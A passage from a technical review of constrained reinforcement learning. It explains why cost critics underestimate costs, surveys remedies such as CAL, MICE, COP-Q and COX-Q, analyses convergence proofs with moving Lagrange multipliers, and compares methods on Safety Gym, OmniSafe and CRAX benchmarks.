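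This is why Stooke and colleagues use separate critics with their PID controller. With separate critics, a new λ takes full effect at the next policy update. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2022) also trains a separate critic for each constraint. Its agents are video-game characters that must, for example, look at a marker 90% of the time and stay off lava 99% of the time.

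Separate critics must still adapt when the policy changes. Suppose a robot can fall into a trap and then incur a cost of 1 at every later step. If the probability of falling in rises from 0 to 0.001 per step, the cost value outside the trap rises from 0 to about 9. This small change in behaviour shifts the target almost as much as the multiplier step did.

The multiplier can also magnify errors when the critics are separate. The error in the combined score is the reward critic's error minus λ times the cost critic's error, so at λ = 10 a cost error of 0.5 shifts the score by 5. Roy and colleagues warn that when an agent takes a long time to learn to meet a constraint, the multiplier can grow large enough to destabilise learning. Like Stooke and colleagues, they rescale the weights to add up to 1, but if the cost weight is ten times the reward weight, a cost error still counts ten times as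 much as a reward error.

### Why cost estimates tend to be too low

A policy that minimises a noisy cost estimate tends to select actions whose cost the critic has underestimated. If ε_a is the error for action a and averages zero, then

E[ min_a (Q_c(s, a) + ε_a) ] ≤ min_a Q_c(s, a)

Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low. The lower of the two estimates is 9.8 in three cases out of four and 10.2 in the fourth, for an average of 9.9.

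Temporal-difference learning can turn this small bias into a large one by copying it into the estimates for earlier states. If every target uses the lower of two such estimates, the long-run bias b satisfies b = 0.99(b − 0.1), so b = −9.9. A true cost of 10 would then be estimated as 0.1. Real biases should be smaller, because a policy doesn't always choose the action with the lowest estimated cost and new data correct some of the errors.

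An actor-critic method moves its policy gradually towards lower cost estimates instead of taking an explicit minimum. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) adapts an argument from earlier work on overestimated rewards. It compares the policies produced by two small updates, one using true costs and the other using estimated costs. If the critic doesn't overestimate the cost of the first policy on average, it underestimates the cost of the second.

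A larger multiplier λ makes this selection stronger. For example, a policy might choose between two actions with the same true reward and cost, where each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. It picks the action with the higher value of estimated reward minus λ times estimated cost. On average, the chosen action's cost estimate is too low by 0.06 at λ = 0.1, by 0.40 at λ = 1 and by 0.56 at λ = 10. The multiplier is often high when the policy is over the cost limit, so the bias is often largest then.

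### Measurements of the bias

Wu and colleagues measured the bias in the cost estimates of SAC-Lag, a min-max version of the off-policy algorithm soft actor-critic (SAC). During training on two tasks, they ran the current policy for 100 episodes at a time and compared its average discounted cost with the critic's estimate. The critic severely underestimated the cost, and the policy often exceeded the cost limit.

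Gao and colleagues ran a similar test on CPO and the PID method, with 1,000 episodes per measurement, and found consistent underestimation across several environments. Both methods are on-policy, so the problem isn't confined to methods that learn from old data.

These measurements don't establish that selection is the cause. An on-policy critic typically learns from the costs that the current policy incurs, so its targets involve no minimum. Slow learning would also produce underestimates, because a new network's outputs start near zero and costs are never negative. Wu and colleagues report a result that fits this explanation on PointButton2, a navigation task with rare costs, where even a deliberately raised estimate was not too high early in training. They attribute this to the difficulty of learning from sparse costs.

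Another of their experiments suggests that slow learning doesn't fully explain why competing off-policy methods miss their cost limits. They gave these methods 10 or 20 training updates per environment step instead of one. The rewards improved, but the methods didn't meet their cost limits any better. If too few updates had been the main reason, the extra updates should have helped them meet the limits.

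### Raising the estimate with an ensemble

The remedy that Wu and colleagues propose, Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL), trains several cost critics on the same data from different starting weights. It uses the estimate

Q_c^UCB = mean + k × standard deviation

where UCB stands for upper confidence bound. For example, suppose four critics estimate a cost of 20, 22, 24 and 26. Their mean is 23 and their standard deviation about 2.2. With k = 0.5, the estimate is 24.1, which is within a limit of 25. With k = 2, it is 27.5, and the multiplier rises. CAL uses k = 0.5 on all but one task, with four critics for locomotion and six for navigation. Each critic's own training target leaves out the added margin, so the margin doesn't accumulate from state to state.

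Without the margin, CAL failed to reach a policy within the limit on two navigation tasks. CAL also uses an augmented Lagrangian penalty to keep the policy from oscillating. The agent then collects more of its data near its final behaviour, the critics' estimates differ less there, and the margin shrinks. In the experiments, the raised estimate moved towards the measured cost during training. CAL earned about as much reward as the best on-policy methods with far fewer samples.

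An ensemble of critics can only detect errors on which its members disagree. If none of them has seen many collisions, they may all predict a cost near zero, and adding the standard deviation barely raises the estimate. This may be why the raised estimate was not too high early in training on PointButton2.

Wu and colleagues also tested CAL on a real advertising platform with 47,244 advertisers, where the policy could change only once a week. The goal was to maximise the advertisers' payments while meeting each one's target return. In the fourth week, CAL achieved a normalised payment of 226 and missed the target return for 17.3% of advertisers, while the best alternative achieved 96 and missed it for 19.5%.

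### Remembering dangerous states

Gao and colleagues raise the estimate only near states that have already proved dangerous. Their method, MICE, stores recently visited states where the agent incurred a cost. It then gives the current state an extra "intrinsic" cost based on its ten nearest neighbours in this memory:

c_I = √( Σ 0.001 / (ℓ² + 0.001) )

where ℓ is the distance to each neighbour. Before normalisation, ten neighbours at a distance of 0.1 give an intrinsic cost of about 0.95, and ten at a distance of 1 give about 0.1. The critic learns from the ordinary cost plus β times this amount. MICE raises β when the critic's estimate is below the cost measured in recent episodes, and lowers β when it is above.

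With this correction, the critic's bias approached zero, and violations fell sharply without much loss of reward. A simpler remedy is to use the larger of two cost critics' estimates. On two navigation tasks, this reduced the bias but didn't remove it. Gao and colleagues attribute the remaining bias to correlation between the two networks.

Some of the improvement may come from a stricter limit, because the intrinsic cost also counts towards the constraint. This lowers the bound on the worst violation after an update by exactly the expected total of the intrinsic cost. But strictness can't explain all of the improvement. When Gao and colleagues replaced the intrinsic cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15, the policy earned less reward, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than 3 did.

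MICE's formula also multiplies β by γⁿ at the nth update, so that the extra cost eventually vanishes and the estimate can converge to the true value. At γ = 0.99, γⁿ is below 1% after 459 updates. Because this schedule is fixed, the correction fades even if the bias remains.

### When the critic also sets the multiplier

A biased cost critic does more harm if its estimates are used to update the multiplier λ as well as the policy. Suppose the estimates are 20% too low in every state and the cost limit is 25. If λ is updated from these estimates, it stops rising when the estimated cost reaches 25, which is a true cost of 31.25. If λ is updated from measured costs, it keeps rising until the true cost is 25. The policy update still uses cost estimates that are 20% too low, but a λ 25% higher than an accurate critic would require cancels the error exactly.

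If the cost critic's estimates are 5 too low for every state and action, they still rank the actions correctly, so the policy gradient is unaffected. But with a cost limit of 25, a multiplier updated using those estimates will settle where the true cost is 30.

CRPO has the same weakness because its switching test relies on its cost critic. With the same constant error, it would keep taking reward steps until the true cost reached 30.

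Adjusting λ based on measured costs can't correct a critic error that varies between states. If the critic misses one hazard entirely, a higher λ makes the agent avoid the other hazards more strictly. The average cost may then meet the limit, but the agent gives up reward unnecessarily and still runs into the hazard the critic missed.

Several min-max methods, including RCPO, the PID method and SDLA, nevertheless set the multiplier from measured costs. Roy and colleagues also do this, averaging the cost over a batch of steps.

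Off-policy methods can't do this as easily, because much of their stored experience comes from older policies with different costs. CAL therefore uses its critics' raised cost estimate to update both the policy and the multiplier. This protects against underestimating costs, but if the estimate is too high, both updates become too cautious.

### What caution costs in reward

Overestimating the cost has the same effect as lowering the limit. The delivery robot from the earlier example earns a reward of 65 at a cost limit of 25. If its critic overestimates the cost by 5, the robot stops at a true cost of 20 and earns 60. At a limit of 10, the same error would halve the reward from 50 to 25, because the trade-off curve is steeper there. For small errors, the lost reward is the error times the best multiplier, λ*.

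Caution about reward estimates adds to the loss. Off-policy methods commonly train two reward critics and use the lower estimate, because maximising a noisy estimate favours actions whose reward is overestimated. *COP-Q* (Li, Zanger and colleagues, 2026) shows why applying this rule separately to reward and safety can be too pessimistic. Suppose one critic estimates a safety score of 10 (higher is safer) and a reward of 2, while another estimates 7 and 6. Taking the lower value of each gives 7 + 2 = 9, which is below both critics' own totals of 12 and 13.

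Choosing the critic with the lower total has the opposite problem. It selects the first critic, which has the more optimistic safety estimate.

COP-Q uses the correlation ρ between the critics' reward and safety estimates to find a compromise. For tasks where a fall ends the episode, it uses

safety estimate = μ_c − 0.71σ_c

reward estimate = μ_r − 0.71σ_r (ρ + √(1 − ρ²))

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation across the critics. The safety estimate is equally cautious for any ρ. The reduction in the reward estimate is 0.71σ_r when ρ = 0, but only about 0.36σ_r when ρ = −0.41, the average correlation on the Humanoid task.

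The table gives the number of falls in 1,000 test episodes, averaged over ten training runs. The second column shows whether reward and safety had separate networks or shared one.

| Method | Networks | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower value of each | Separate | 16 | 19 | 22 | 912 |
| Lower value of each | Shared | 19 | 88 | 21 | 970 |
| Lower total | Shared | 253 | 62 | 31 | 968 |
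| COP-Q | Shared | 7 | 13 | 23 | 31 |

COP-Q's advantage on Humanoid is very large, but the other methods fell in more than 90% of episodes there. They had probably not learned to walk in the time allowed, so the result reflects learning speed at least as much as caution.

The loss of reward from caution was clearer on navigation tasks with a cost limit of 10. CAL and a simpler min-max method with the same kind of raised cost estimate ended with almost no cost, far below the limit, and much less reward than COP-Q. This comparison may overstate CAL's caution, because all the off-policy methods made one training update per environment step, whereas Wu and colleagues used 20 for CAL on most tasks.

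COP-Q works poorly when the safety signal is rare and binary, as many real signals are, including collisions. In the tests above, the safety signal combined staying upright with forward speed. When Li and colleagues reduced it to staying upright, COP-Q lost its safety advantage over separate critics and became unstable on Hopper and Humanoid. The critics' safety estimates then vary so little that the correlation is hard to measure. If their standard deviation is a hundredth of the reward estimates', a 1% error in the covariance can become a 100% error in the correction.

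### Errors during exploration

An off-policy agent can collect data with a policy that explores more than the one it is training. Underestimated costs then affect both which dangers the agent meets during training and what it learns from them. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) try to control both effects with COX-Q (*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*).

COX-Q explores by shifting the policy's average action in a direction that raises an optimistic estimate of the reward. If the estimated cost is already over the limit, it first removes any part of the shift that would raise the estimated cost or lower the estimated reward. It also shortens the shift to keep the estimated cost within the limit. For example, if the limit is 10, the estimated cost is 8 and the full shift would add 4, COX-Q makes only half the shift.

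To counter underestimation, each COX-Q critic predicts a range of possible total costs instead of a single average. COX-Q then pools the critics' predictions and discards the lowest ones. For example, the predictions 0, 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 have a mean of 3, which rises to 4.5 without the two zeros. The engineer has to choose how many predictions to discard, as with k in CAL.

The exploration rule depends on the accuracy of the cost estimate. If the true cost in the example were 11 instead of 8, the agent would keep exploring when it was already over the limit. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't control costs effectively while the critics are unreliable, especially early in training. As a partial safeguard, COX-Q also compares recent measured costs with the limit and explores less when they exceed it. In tests on locomotion, navigation and simulated driving, it learned from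 relatively few samples and kept costs under control during data collection.

### Reward and cost in one network

Separate reward and cost critics can still interfere with each other if they share the early layers of a neural network, because both must then use the features those layers compute from the state.

Suppose a robot has three states. A state near the goal has a reward value of 100 and a cost value of 0, a state near a hazard has 0 and 1, and an empty corridor has 0 and 0. If the shared layers can produce only one number per state, training to minimise the total squared error makes that number separate the goal from the other two states. The cost output then predicts about 0.5 for both the hazard and the corridor, which is right on average but doesn't show the policy which state is dangerous. A real network has many features, so the effect should be milder. Giving the cost error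 more weight would make the cost output more accurate and the reward output less accurate.

The same competition can occur in ordinary actor-critic methods when the policy and the critic share layers. Reward and cost critics probably compete in this way too, particularly when their values differ greatly in scale, but this is an inference.

The COP-Q experiments provide some direct evidence. The methods in the first two rows of the table use the same rule for choosing estimates and differ mainly in whether reward and safety share a network. Sharing raised the number of falls on Walker2d from 19 to 88 but made almost no difference on Hopper and Ant. On Humanoid, both versions nearly always fell. Li and colleagues didn't design the comparison to test sharing, and COP-Q, which uses a shared network, had the fewest falls on three of the four robots. Sharing can apparently do harm, but a good estimation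 rule may outweigh that harm.

### Training without critics

SB-TRPO, by Wagner and colleagues, can avoid a critic's errors by estimating advantages without one, using the total reward and cost of complete episodes (the Monte Carlo version). The alternative is generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which combines observed rewards and costs with a learned critic's predictions. GAE estimates are less noisy, but any bias in the critic also biases them.

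Wagner and colleagues compared the two versions on four tasks. Each cell below gives the average reward, with the share of episodes without violations in brackets. An episode with any violation counts as 0 reward. A higher β puts more weight on reducing cost in each update.

| Version | Car Goal | Point Goal | Car Circle | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, β = 0.75 | 1.4 (66%) | 1.6 (68%) | 7.5 (99%) | 48 (98%) |
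| GAE, β = 0.75 | 5.9 (40%) | 5.0 (51%) | 10.2 (96%) | 0.67 (100%) |
| GAE, β = 0.8 | 2.3 (62%) | 1.7 (69%) | 8 (99%) | 18 (98%) |

On the first three tasks, the version with critics earned more reward at the same β but was less safe. An underestimated cost would have this effect. On Swimmer, however, the critics made the policy slightly safer and almost eliminated its reward. The experiment changed both the noise and the bias in the estimates, and it didn't test the reward and cost critics separately.

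Raising β to 0.8 removed most of the difference on the first three tasks, so Wagner and colleagues conclude that the two versions offer similar trade-offs. Swimmer fits that conclusion less well, with a reward of 18 against 48 at the same level of safety, but the results varied so much between runs that the gap may be noise. They chose the Monte Carlo version for their main experiments to save computation, since it has no critics to train and each update took about a thirtieth of the time.

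## Does existing theory account for this distortion?

Existing theory partly accounts for this distortion. A few convergence proofs track the critic's error as the policy and the multiplier change, but most either use exact values or require the error to stay below a very small fixed bound.

### Exact values and fixed errors

The main theorem for NPG-PD uses exact values, so its critic can't lag or underestimate a cost. The 2018 proof for RCPO includes a learned critic, but it covers only the limit of infinitely many iterations, where the critic has time to settle between changes to the policy and λ. The proof by Ma and colleagues for learned safety indices assumes the critic is already correct.

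Theorems for large state spaces usually allow some approximation error but bound its size. Lu and colleagues compare these bounds for four last-iterate methods, including one that Mondal and Aggarwal published in 2026. The table shows how small the error must be, ignoring constants, for the final policy to come within ε of the best reward and the cost limit.

| Method | Largest permitted error | At ε = 0.1 | Effect of halving ε |
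|---|---|---|---|
| Augmented Lagrangian, May 2026 | ε¹⁶ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 65,536 times smaller |
| RPG-PD, 2023 | ε⁸ | 10⁻⁸ | 256 times smaller |
| Mondal and Aggarwal, 2026 | ε⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 64 times smaller |
| Dual descent, Lu and colleagues, October 2026 | ε⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 16 times smaller |

For comparison, rounding errors in double-precision arithmetic are about 10⁻¹⁶. The October result sets a far looser limit than the others, but a neural network is still unlikely to meet it.

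This error also differs in kind from a critic's lag. Lu and colleagues define it as the irreducible approximation error of a restricted class of policies, so it depends on what the chosen features can represent and doesn't shrink with more training. A lagging critic may be able to represent the right values but not have learned them yet. An engineer could try to count the lag as part of the permitted error, but the lag would then have to stay below the limit throughout training. In the worst-case state of the earlier calculation, the lag was 5.8.

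### Evaluating the policy before each update

CRPO's theorem does include the error of a learned critic. CRPO keeps that error small by holding the policy fixed while temporal-difference learning runs. Because it has separate critics and no multiplier, nothing changes the critics' targets during this time. This takes a lot of computation, since the number of critic updates in each round grows with the length of the run. Practical implementations usually make far fewer updates than the theorem requires.

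*Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gives a separate error term for each type of policy update. Its method, DRCORL, learns only from a fixed dataset. It trains a diffusion model to imitate the policy that produced the data, then trains a simpler policy with a penalty for deviating from that model. Like PCRPO, it switches between reward updates and cost updates, and combines the two near the cost limit.

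For a reward update, the proof shows that

reward shortfall ≤ D/η + 2ηSAM²/(1 − γ)³ + [3(1 + ηM)/(1 − γ)²] × E

Here D is how much closer the update brings the policy to the optimal one, η is the step size, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and M is the largest possible reward or cost per step. E is the critic error, and its definition depends on the update:

- For a reward update, E is the reward critic's error.
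- For a cost update, E is the cost critic's error.
- When the method combines gradients that agree, E is half of each error, because the update averages the two gradients.

The proof treats conflicting gradients as a separate case. In the three cases above, neither critic's error has a weight above 1. Switching between objectives therefore avoids the distortion that a large λ causes in min-max methods.

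The factor in front of E is still very large, about 30,000 at γ = 0.99 and a small step size. If rewards are at most 1 per step, no policy can fall short by more than 100, so the bound is informative only when E is below about 0.003. E is the square root of the sum of squared errors over all state-action pairs, so an error of 0.001 in each of 10,000 pairs gives E = 0.1, which adds 3,000 to the bound.

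Guo and colleagues then replace every critic error with a single constant, which they assume a large and varied enough dataset can make small. This removes any lag in the critics from the analysis, although the program updates them only once per policy step. The policy updates also require the value of the current policy, but the proof defines values with a maximum over the next action, which gives the value of an optimal policy. Finally, the proof leaves out the diffusion penalty and covers only finite state and action sets, so it has little bearing on the method they tested.

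### Following the critic and the multiplier together

The closest existing treatment of a moving multiplier is by Panda and Bhatnagar (2023), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Three-Timescale Constrained Actor-Critic and Constrained Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms*. Their algorithm updates a combined critic, a policy and a multiplier after every step of experience, with step sizes proportional to

critic: t^(−ω), policy: t^(−σ), multiplier: t^(−β), where 0 < ω < σ < β ≤ 1

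The task is to minimise a long-run average cost q while keeping a second average cost c below a limit d. The critic therefore learns from the combined signal q + λ(c − d). The update to the multiplier λ uses a running average of the measured cost c, so bias in the critic can't affect it directly.

The critic estimates the value of a state as vᵀf(s), where f(s) is a list of features that the engineer chooses in advance and v is a list of weights that the algorithm learns. For a given policy and multiplier, temporal-difference learning aims at the weights v* that solve

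A v* + b = 0

where A = E[ f(s)(f(s′) − f(s))ᵀ ] and b is the average of f(s) times the amount by which the combined signal exceeds its long-run average. A depends on the policy and the features. Only b depends on λ, so the target moves in a straight line as λ changes. Panda and Bhatnagar prove that changing the multiplier by Δλ moves v* by at most

[ 2N(U_c + U_d)/ν ] × |Δλ|

where N is the number of constraints, U_c is the largest cost per step and U_d is the largest limit. The constant ν > 0 measures how strongly temporal-difference learning pulls the weights towards their target. With one constraint, costs of up to 1, a limit of 0.1 and ν = 0.01, raising λ by 0.1 can move the target by up to 22.

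Multiplier drift enters the proof in two places. The first is the critic's error, e_t = v_t − v*_t. Apart from the effect of a projection that keeps the weights bounded, it changes by

e_{t+1} = e_t + (critic step) + (v*_t − v*_{t+1})

The last bracket is the movement of the target, which comes partly from the policy step and partly from the multiplier step. Because the multiplier has the smaller steps, Panda and Bhatnagar absorb its contribution into the policy's. Up to logarithmic factors, the average squared critic error is then of order

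t^(−(1−ω)) + t^(−ω) + t^(−2(σ−ω))

The first term comes mainly from the initial error, the second from noise and the third from the moving target.

The second place is the policy's objective, which changes whenever λ changes. Some of the policy's earlier progress may not carry over to the new objective. This adds a term of order t^(−(β−σ)).

Panda and Bhatnagar choose ω = 0.4, σ = 0.6 and β = 1, which makes the largest terms shrink at the same rate, t^(−0.4). Reducing the squared gradient to ε, apart from a constant approximation error, therefore takes on the order of 1/ε^2.5 steps. Halving ε multiplies the number of steps by about 5.7. The rate matches an earlier one for unconstrained actor-critic training, so the constraint doesn't worsen the exponent. It can still make the constants much larger, because they grow with the cap on λ.

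With these step sizes, multiplier drift has very little effect on the critic. By itself it would add a term of order t^(−1.2) to the squared error, compared with t^(−0.4) for policy drift. Ignoring constants, these terms are about 0.00000006 and 0.004 after a million steps. Drift in the policy's objective matters more because its term also shrinks only as t^(−0.4).

The multiplier's effect on the critic is small because the multiplier almost stops moving. If its step size is exactly 1/t and the measured cost stays 0.1 over the limit, λ rises by about 1.4 in the first million steps. It then needs nearly two trillion more steps to rise by the same amount again. But RCPO's multiplier step size barely shrinks during training, and engineers often keep theirs constant. The theorem therefore shows that the lag disappears if the multiplier slows down enough, but it doesn't give the size of the lag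 at a normal training speed.

### What the three-timescale theorem leaves open

A small gradient doesn't mean that the policy meets the cost limit. The theorem concerns the gradient for the current multiplier, and in the two-action example that gradient is zero for every policy when λ = 1. So a policy that takes the risky action half the time satisfies the theorem's criterion, although the cost limit is 0.3. Panda and Bhatnagar cite a 2012 result by Bhatnagar and Lakshmanan that the same kind of algorithm eventually reaches a locally optimal policy within the constraints, but that result gives no convergence rate.

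Because the theorem assumes fixed features, it also excludes interference between reward and cost inside a network. With the single shared feature of the earlier three-state example, a critic would never learn to tell the hazard from the corridor. The theorem includes such errors in a constant approximation error, which must cover every policy and every multiplier up to the cap. If the features can approximate the reward and cost values to within 0.1 each, a cap of 100 allows a combined error of up to 0.1 + 100 × 0.1 = 10.1.

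The natural-gradient version has a further problem. For every state and action, its proof requires

xᵀΨΨᵀx ≥ K‖x‖² for every vector x

where Ψ = ∇log π(a|s) and K > 0. If the policy has two or more parameters, some nonzero x is perpendicular to Ψ, and the left side is zero. As written, the condition can hold only for a policy with a single parameter. The result for the ordinary gradient is therefore the sounder of the two.

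*Improving Sample Complexity of Critic-Actor Algorithms* (Panda and Bhatnagar, 2025) reduces the number of samples to the order of 1/ε², so halving ε only quadruples it. The algorithm reverses the roles of policy and critic, so the policy updates fastest, the critic more slowly, and the multiplier still slowest. An ordinary actor-critic method evaluates a policy and then improves it, as in policy iteration. The reversed version resembles value iteration, because the policy responds almost immediately to each change in the estimated values.

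The result suggests that a critic doesn't have to be faster than the policy for training to converge, though both algorithms keep the multiplier slower than the critic. The 2025 critic again combines reward and cost and uses linear, fixed features, so the better rate doesn't extend the theory to features that a network learns.

### PPO with a learned critic

In *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (October 2026), Su, Liu and colleagues study PPO when it reuses each batch of experience for several updates. This setting is closer to the algorithms that engineers use, but it has no constraints. The critic learns from complete returns, and its ideal parameters w*(θ) depend on the policy parameters θ. Each policy update therefore moves the critic's target, and the critic's error distorts the next policy update.

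Su and colleagues summarise this feedback in a coupling coefficient:

ρ = constant × (policy step size / critic step size)²

If ρ is below 1, their bounds on the policy gradient and the critic error still hold, but are multiplied by 1/(1 − ρ). The feedback therefore doubles the bounds at ρ = 0.5 and makes them 10 times as large at ρ = 0.9. Halving the policy's step size cuts ρ to a quarter of its value. Having ρ below 1 is sufficient but not necessary, so training may also work when ρ is above 1.

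The constant ρ depends on how much the advantage estimates rely on the critic. GAE controls this with a mixing parameter, where 0 means relying on the critic's prediction for the next state and 1 means using the complete return. At 1, ρ is zero because the critic only supplies a baseline for each state, and subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average policy gradient. At 0.95, with γ = 0.99 and long episodes, ρ is still about 71% of its value when the parameter is 0, if the other constants stay the same.

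The squared gradient and the squared critic error both shrink as T^(−2/5), where T is the number of updates, when the policy step size is proportional to T^(−3/5) and the critic step size to T^(−2/5). Panda and Bhatnagar's 2023 analysis has the same exponents. Reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε^3.5 fresh episodes, because a larger T also requires larger batches.

These results rest on strong assumptions about the critic. It must represent the true values exactly, its loss must have a well-behaved minimum, and w* must change smoothly with the policy. Su and colleagues state that their guarantees don't cover unrestricted neural PPO. In a small experiment on an eight-step chain, the interaction between critic error and clipping was about five times larger with a slow critic than with a fast one. This supports the mechanism, but the experiment didn't test the predicted rate.

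### What adding a multiplier would require

Su and colleagues keep the reward fixed throughout training. In a min-max method with a combined critic, w* would depend on λ as well as θ, and the policy's objective would change with every multiplier update. A rough extension of their argument adds two terms, ignoring constants:

- (multiplier step size / critic step size)² to the critic error, and
- multiplier step size / policy step size to the squared policy gradient.

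The first term stays at T^(−2/5) as long as the multiplier's step size is no larger than T^(−3/5), the same as the policy's. The second term requires a smaller step size, T^(−1). Panda and Bhatnagar chose the same three exponents. But with steps of size T^(−1), the total distance λ can move in T updates is bounded, however large T is. The engineer would have to choose the constant multiplying T^(−1) so that λ could get from its starting value to λ*, which is unknown.

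Separate critics would remove λ from the targets, but the error in the combined score could still be up to 1 + λ times as large as a single critic's error. Because ρ depends on the square of this factor, λ = 10 could make ρ 121 times larger, and the policy would have to move 11 times more slowly relative to the critics to compensate. Dividing the objective by 1 + λ, as Stooke and colleagues do, would remove most of this increase.

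Using complete returns might be simpler. If the program computes the combined return with the current λ, an outdated critic only supplies a baseline, so it adds noise but doesn't bias the average gradient. The effects of reusing data and clipping would remain.

### Shared features and certificates

Learned features would change the 2023 argument more fundamentally. The matrix A depends on the features, so training a shared network on the cost would move the reward critic's target even if the policy and λ stayed fixed. Learning the features could also make the critic more sensitive to λ. If two features become nearly proportional, ν approaches zero, and the bound on how far a change in λ can move the target grows without limit. For example, the bound becomes ten times larger when ν falls from 0.01 to 0.001.

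A learned certificate would also move the critic's target. Suppose the policy's penalty at each step is λ max(0, L(s′) − L(s)), and an update changes the Lyapunov candidate L by at most δ in any state. The penalty can then change by up to 2λδ per step, and its discounted total by up to 2λδ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 and λ = 10, changing L by only 0.01 can shift the critic's target by 20. The four-speed proof by Ma and colleagues includes a moving certificate, but it assumes a correct critic, which removes this effect.

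None of the five papers discussed here includes a certificate loss, so none gives a bound that covers one together with neural critics with shared features and a moving multiplier. The two by Panda and Bhatnagar have a moving multiplier but fixed linear features. Su and colleagues allow a more general critic but have no multiplier. Guo and colleagues treat the critic error as a constant set by the dataset, and the October 2026 paper by Lu and colleagues treats it as a limit on what the policy's features can represent. CRPO's theorem has a version for wide neural networks, but its critics are separate and it has no multiplier. Other work may cover more of the combination.

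## Which family does better in direct comparisons?

No family consistently does best. The ranking changes with the task, the cost limit and the settings of the underlying learning algorithm. Few benchmarks include a weighted sum with a tuned fixed weight.

### Safety Gym and its successors

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated navigation tasks, made comparisons easier. A point robot, a two-wheeled car or a four-legged robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box. The cost is 1 for every step in which the robot does something unsafe, such as entering a hazard zone, hitting an obstacle or pressing the wrong button. The layout changes in every episode, so the robot can't memorise one safe route.

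Ray, Achiam and Amodei published the first results in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They averaged results over 18 tasks, with three training runs each, and divided every result by that of PPO trained without constraints. "Excess cost" is how far the final policy's cost exceeds the limit.

| Method | Final reward | Excess cost | Average cost during training |
|---|---|---|---|
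| Unconstrained PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Min-max PPO | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Min-max TRPO | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The min-max methods came close to meeting the limit but kept only a quarter to a third of the reward. CPO earned more, largely by breaking the limit. Ray and colleagues were surprised that CPO did so poorly compared with such simple methods. They didn't test a fixed weight, because a designer can't check before training which weight will give the required level of safety, and they couldn't test CRPO because it didn't exist yet. Min-max PPO has been a standard baseline since.

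*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended the suite with more robots, camera images, teams of agents and tasks that limit a walking robot's speed. In its results, min-max PPO met the cost limit on 14 of 20 navigation tasks, the PID method on 9 and CPO on 8. Some of these successes mean little because the agent earned almost no reward. On the four-legged robot's button task, for example, min-max PPO used 3% of its cost allowance and earned 1% of the unconstrained reward.

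The results page *On-Policy Algorithms* from OmniSafe, a software library that many later papers use, covers 14 Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25 and 10 million training steps. For each method, the table counts the tasks on which average cost stayed within the limit.

| Method | Velocity tasks (of 6) | Navigation tasks (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max PPO | 5 | 3 |
| RCPO | 6 | 2 |
| PID with PPO | 6 | 2 |
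| PID with TRPO | 6 | 4 |
| CPO | 6 | 0 |
| PCPO | 6 | 1 |
| P3O (exterior penalty) | 4 | 0 |

The methods differed little on the velocity tasks. On the navigation tasks, min-max methods did somewhat better than the trust-region and penalty methods, but none met the limit on more than half the tasks. The averages also leave out large differences between runs. For example, min-max PPO's cost on one button task was 55.5 ± 89.6.

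A much cruder approach, which ends the episode once the cost reaches 25, met the limit on all 14 tasks. The agent loses all further reward when the episode ends. On one of the harder car tasks, PPO with this rule earned a reward of 6.6, compared with 1.6 for min-max PPO. The rule requires being able to stop at any moment, which is possible in a simulator but may not be safe for a car on a motorway.

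### All three families on one benchmark

OmniSafe lists no results for CRPO or for a fixed weight. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) tested both alongside min-max methods on eight simulated tasks at three difficulty levels, with ten runs per setting and 500 million steps per run. The cost limit was again 25.

The comparison also includes P3O and FOCOPS (first-order constrained optimization in policy space), which mix ideas from different families. P3O penalises only cost above the limit, but in this comparison its penalty factor rises by 10% when the policy is over the limit and falls by 10% otherwise. FOCOPS limits the size of each policy update and learns a multiplier.

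The last column of the table below counts the settings in which a method earned the highest reward among all methods with a cost below 25. Unconstrained PPO and a state-augmentation method did so in the other three settings.

| Method | Cost below 25 (of 24) | Cost at most 27 (of 24) | Best safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| Min-max PPO | 23 | 24 | 2 |
| PID | 19 | 24 | 1 |
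| CRPO | 14 | 21 | 3 |
| P3O | 17 | 21 | 8 |
| FOCOPS | 20 | 23 | 6 |

Seven of CRPO's ten failures had costs between 25.0 and 26.3, just above the pass mark of 25, while the fixed weight's failures ranged from 34 to 418. Counting only passes and failures hides this difference, so CRPO looks little safer than the fixed weight. A method that aims for the limit will often land slightly above it, so a strict pass mark favours methods that stay well below. The pass mark also affects which method is counted as having the best reward. On the easiest Point Goal task, FOCOPS had a reward of 37.2 at a cost of 25.1 and min-max PPO had a reward of 34.3 at a cost of 24.9, so min-max PPO counts as the winner.

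The fixed weight was 1 on every task, so its results show, as the 2018 robot experiment had, that one weight doesn't suit all tasks. They don't show how well a weight tuned for each task would do. Even so, the fixed weight sometimes did very well. The next table gives the reward on four of the tasks at the middle difficulty level, with the cost in brackets.

| Method | Point Circle | Reacher Reach | Walker Pathway | Humanoid Velocity |
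|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | 82.8 (9.3) | 144.9 (51.4) | 5,121 (7.8) | 1,542 (0.4) |
| Min-max PPO | 64.5 (24.2) | 66.6 (24.9) | 6,823 (20.0) | 1,594 (13.9) |
| PID | 68.9 (26.5) | 129.9 (26.1) | 4,186 (13.3) | 1,259 (9.0) |
| CRPO | 88.4 (24.4) | 186.9 (23.0) | 785 (7.0) | 2,953 (30.0) |

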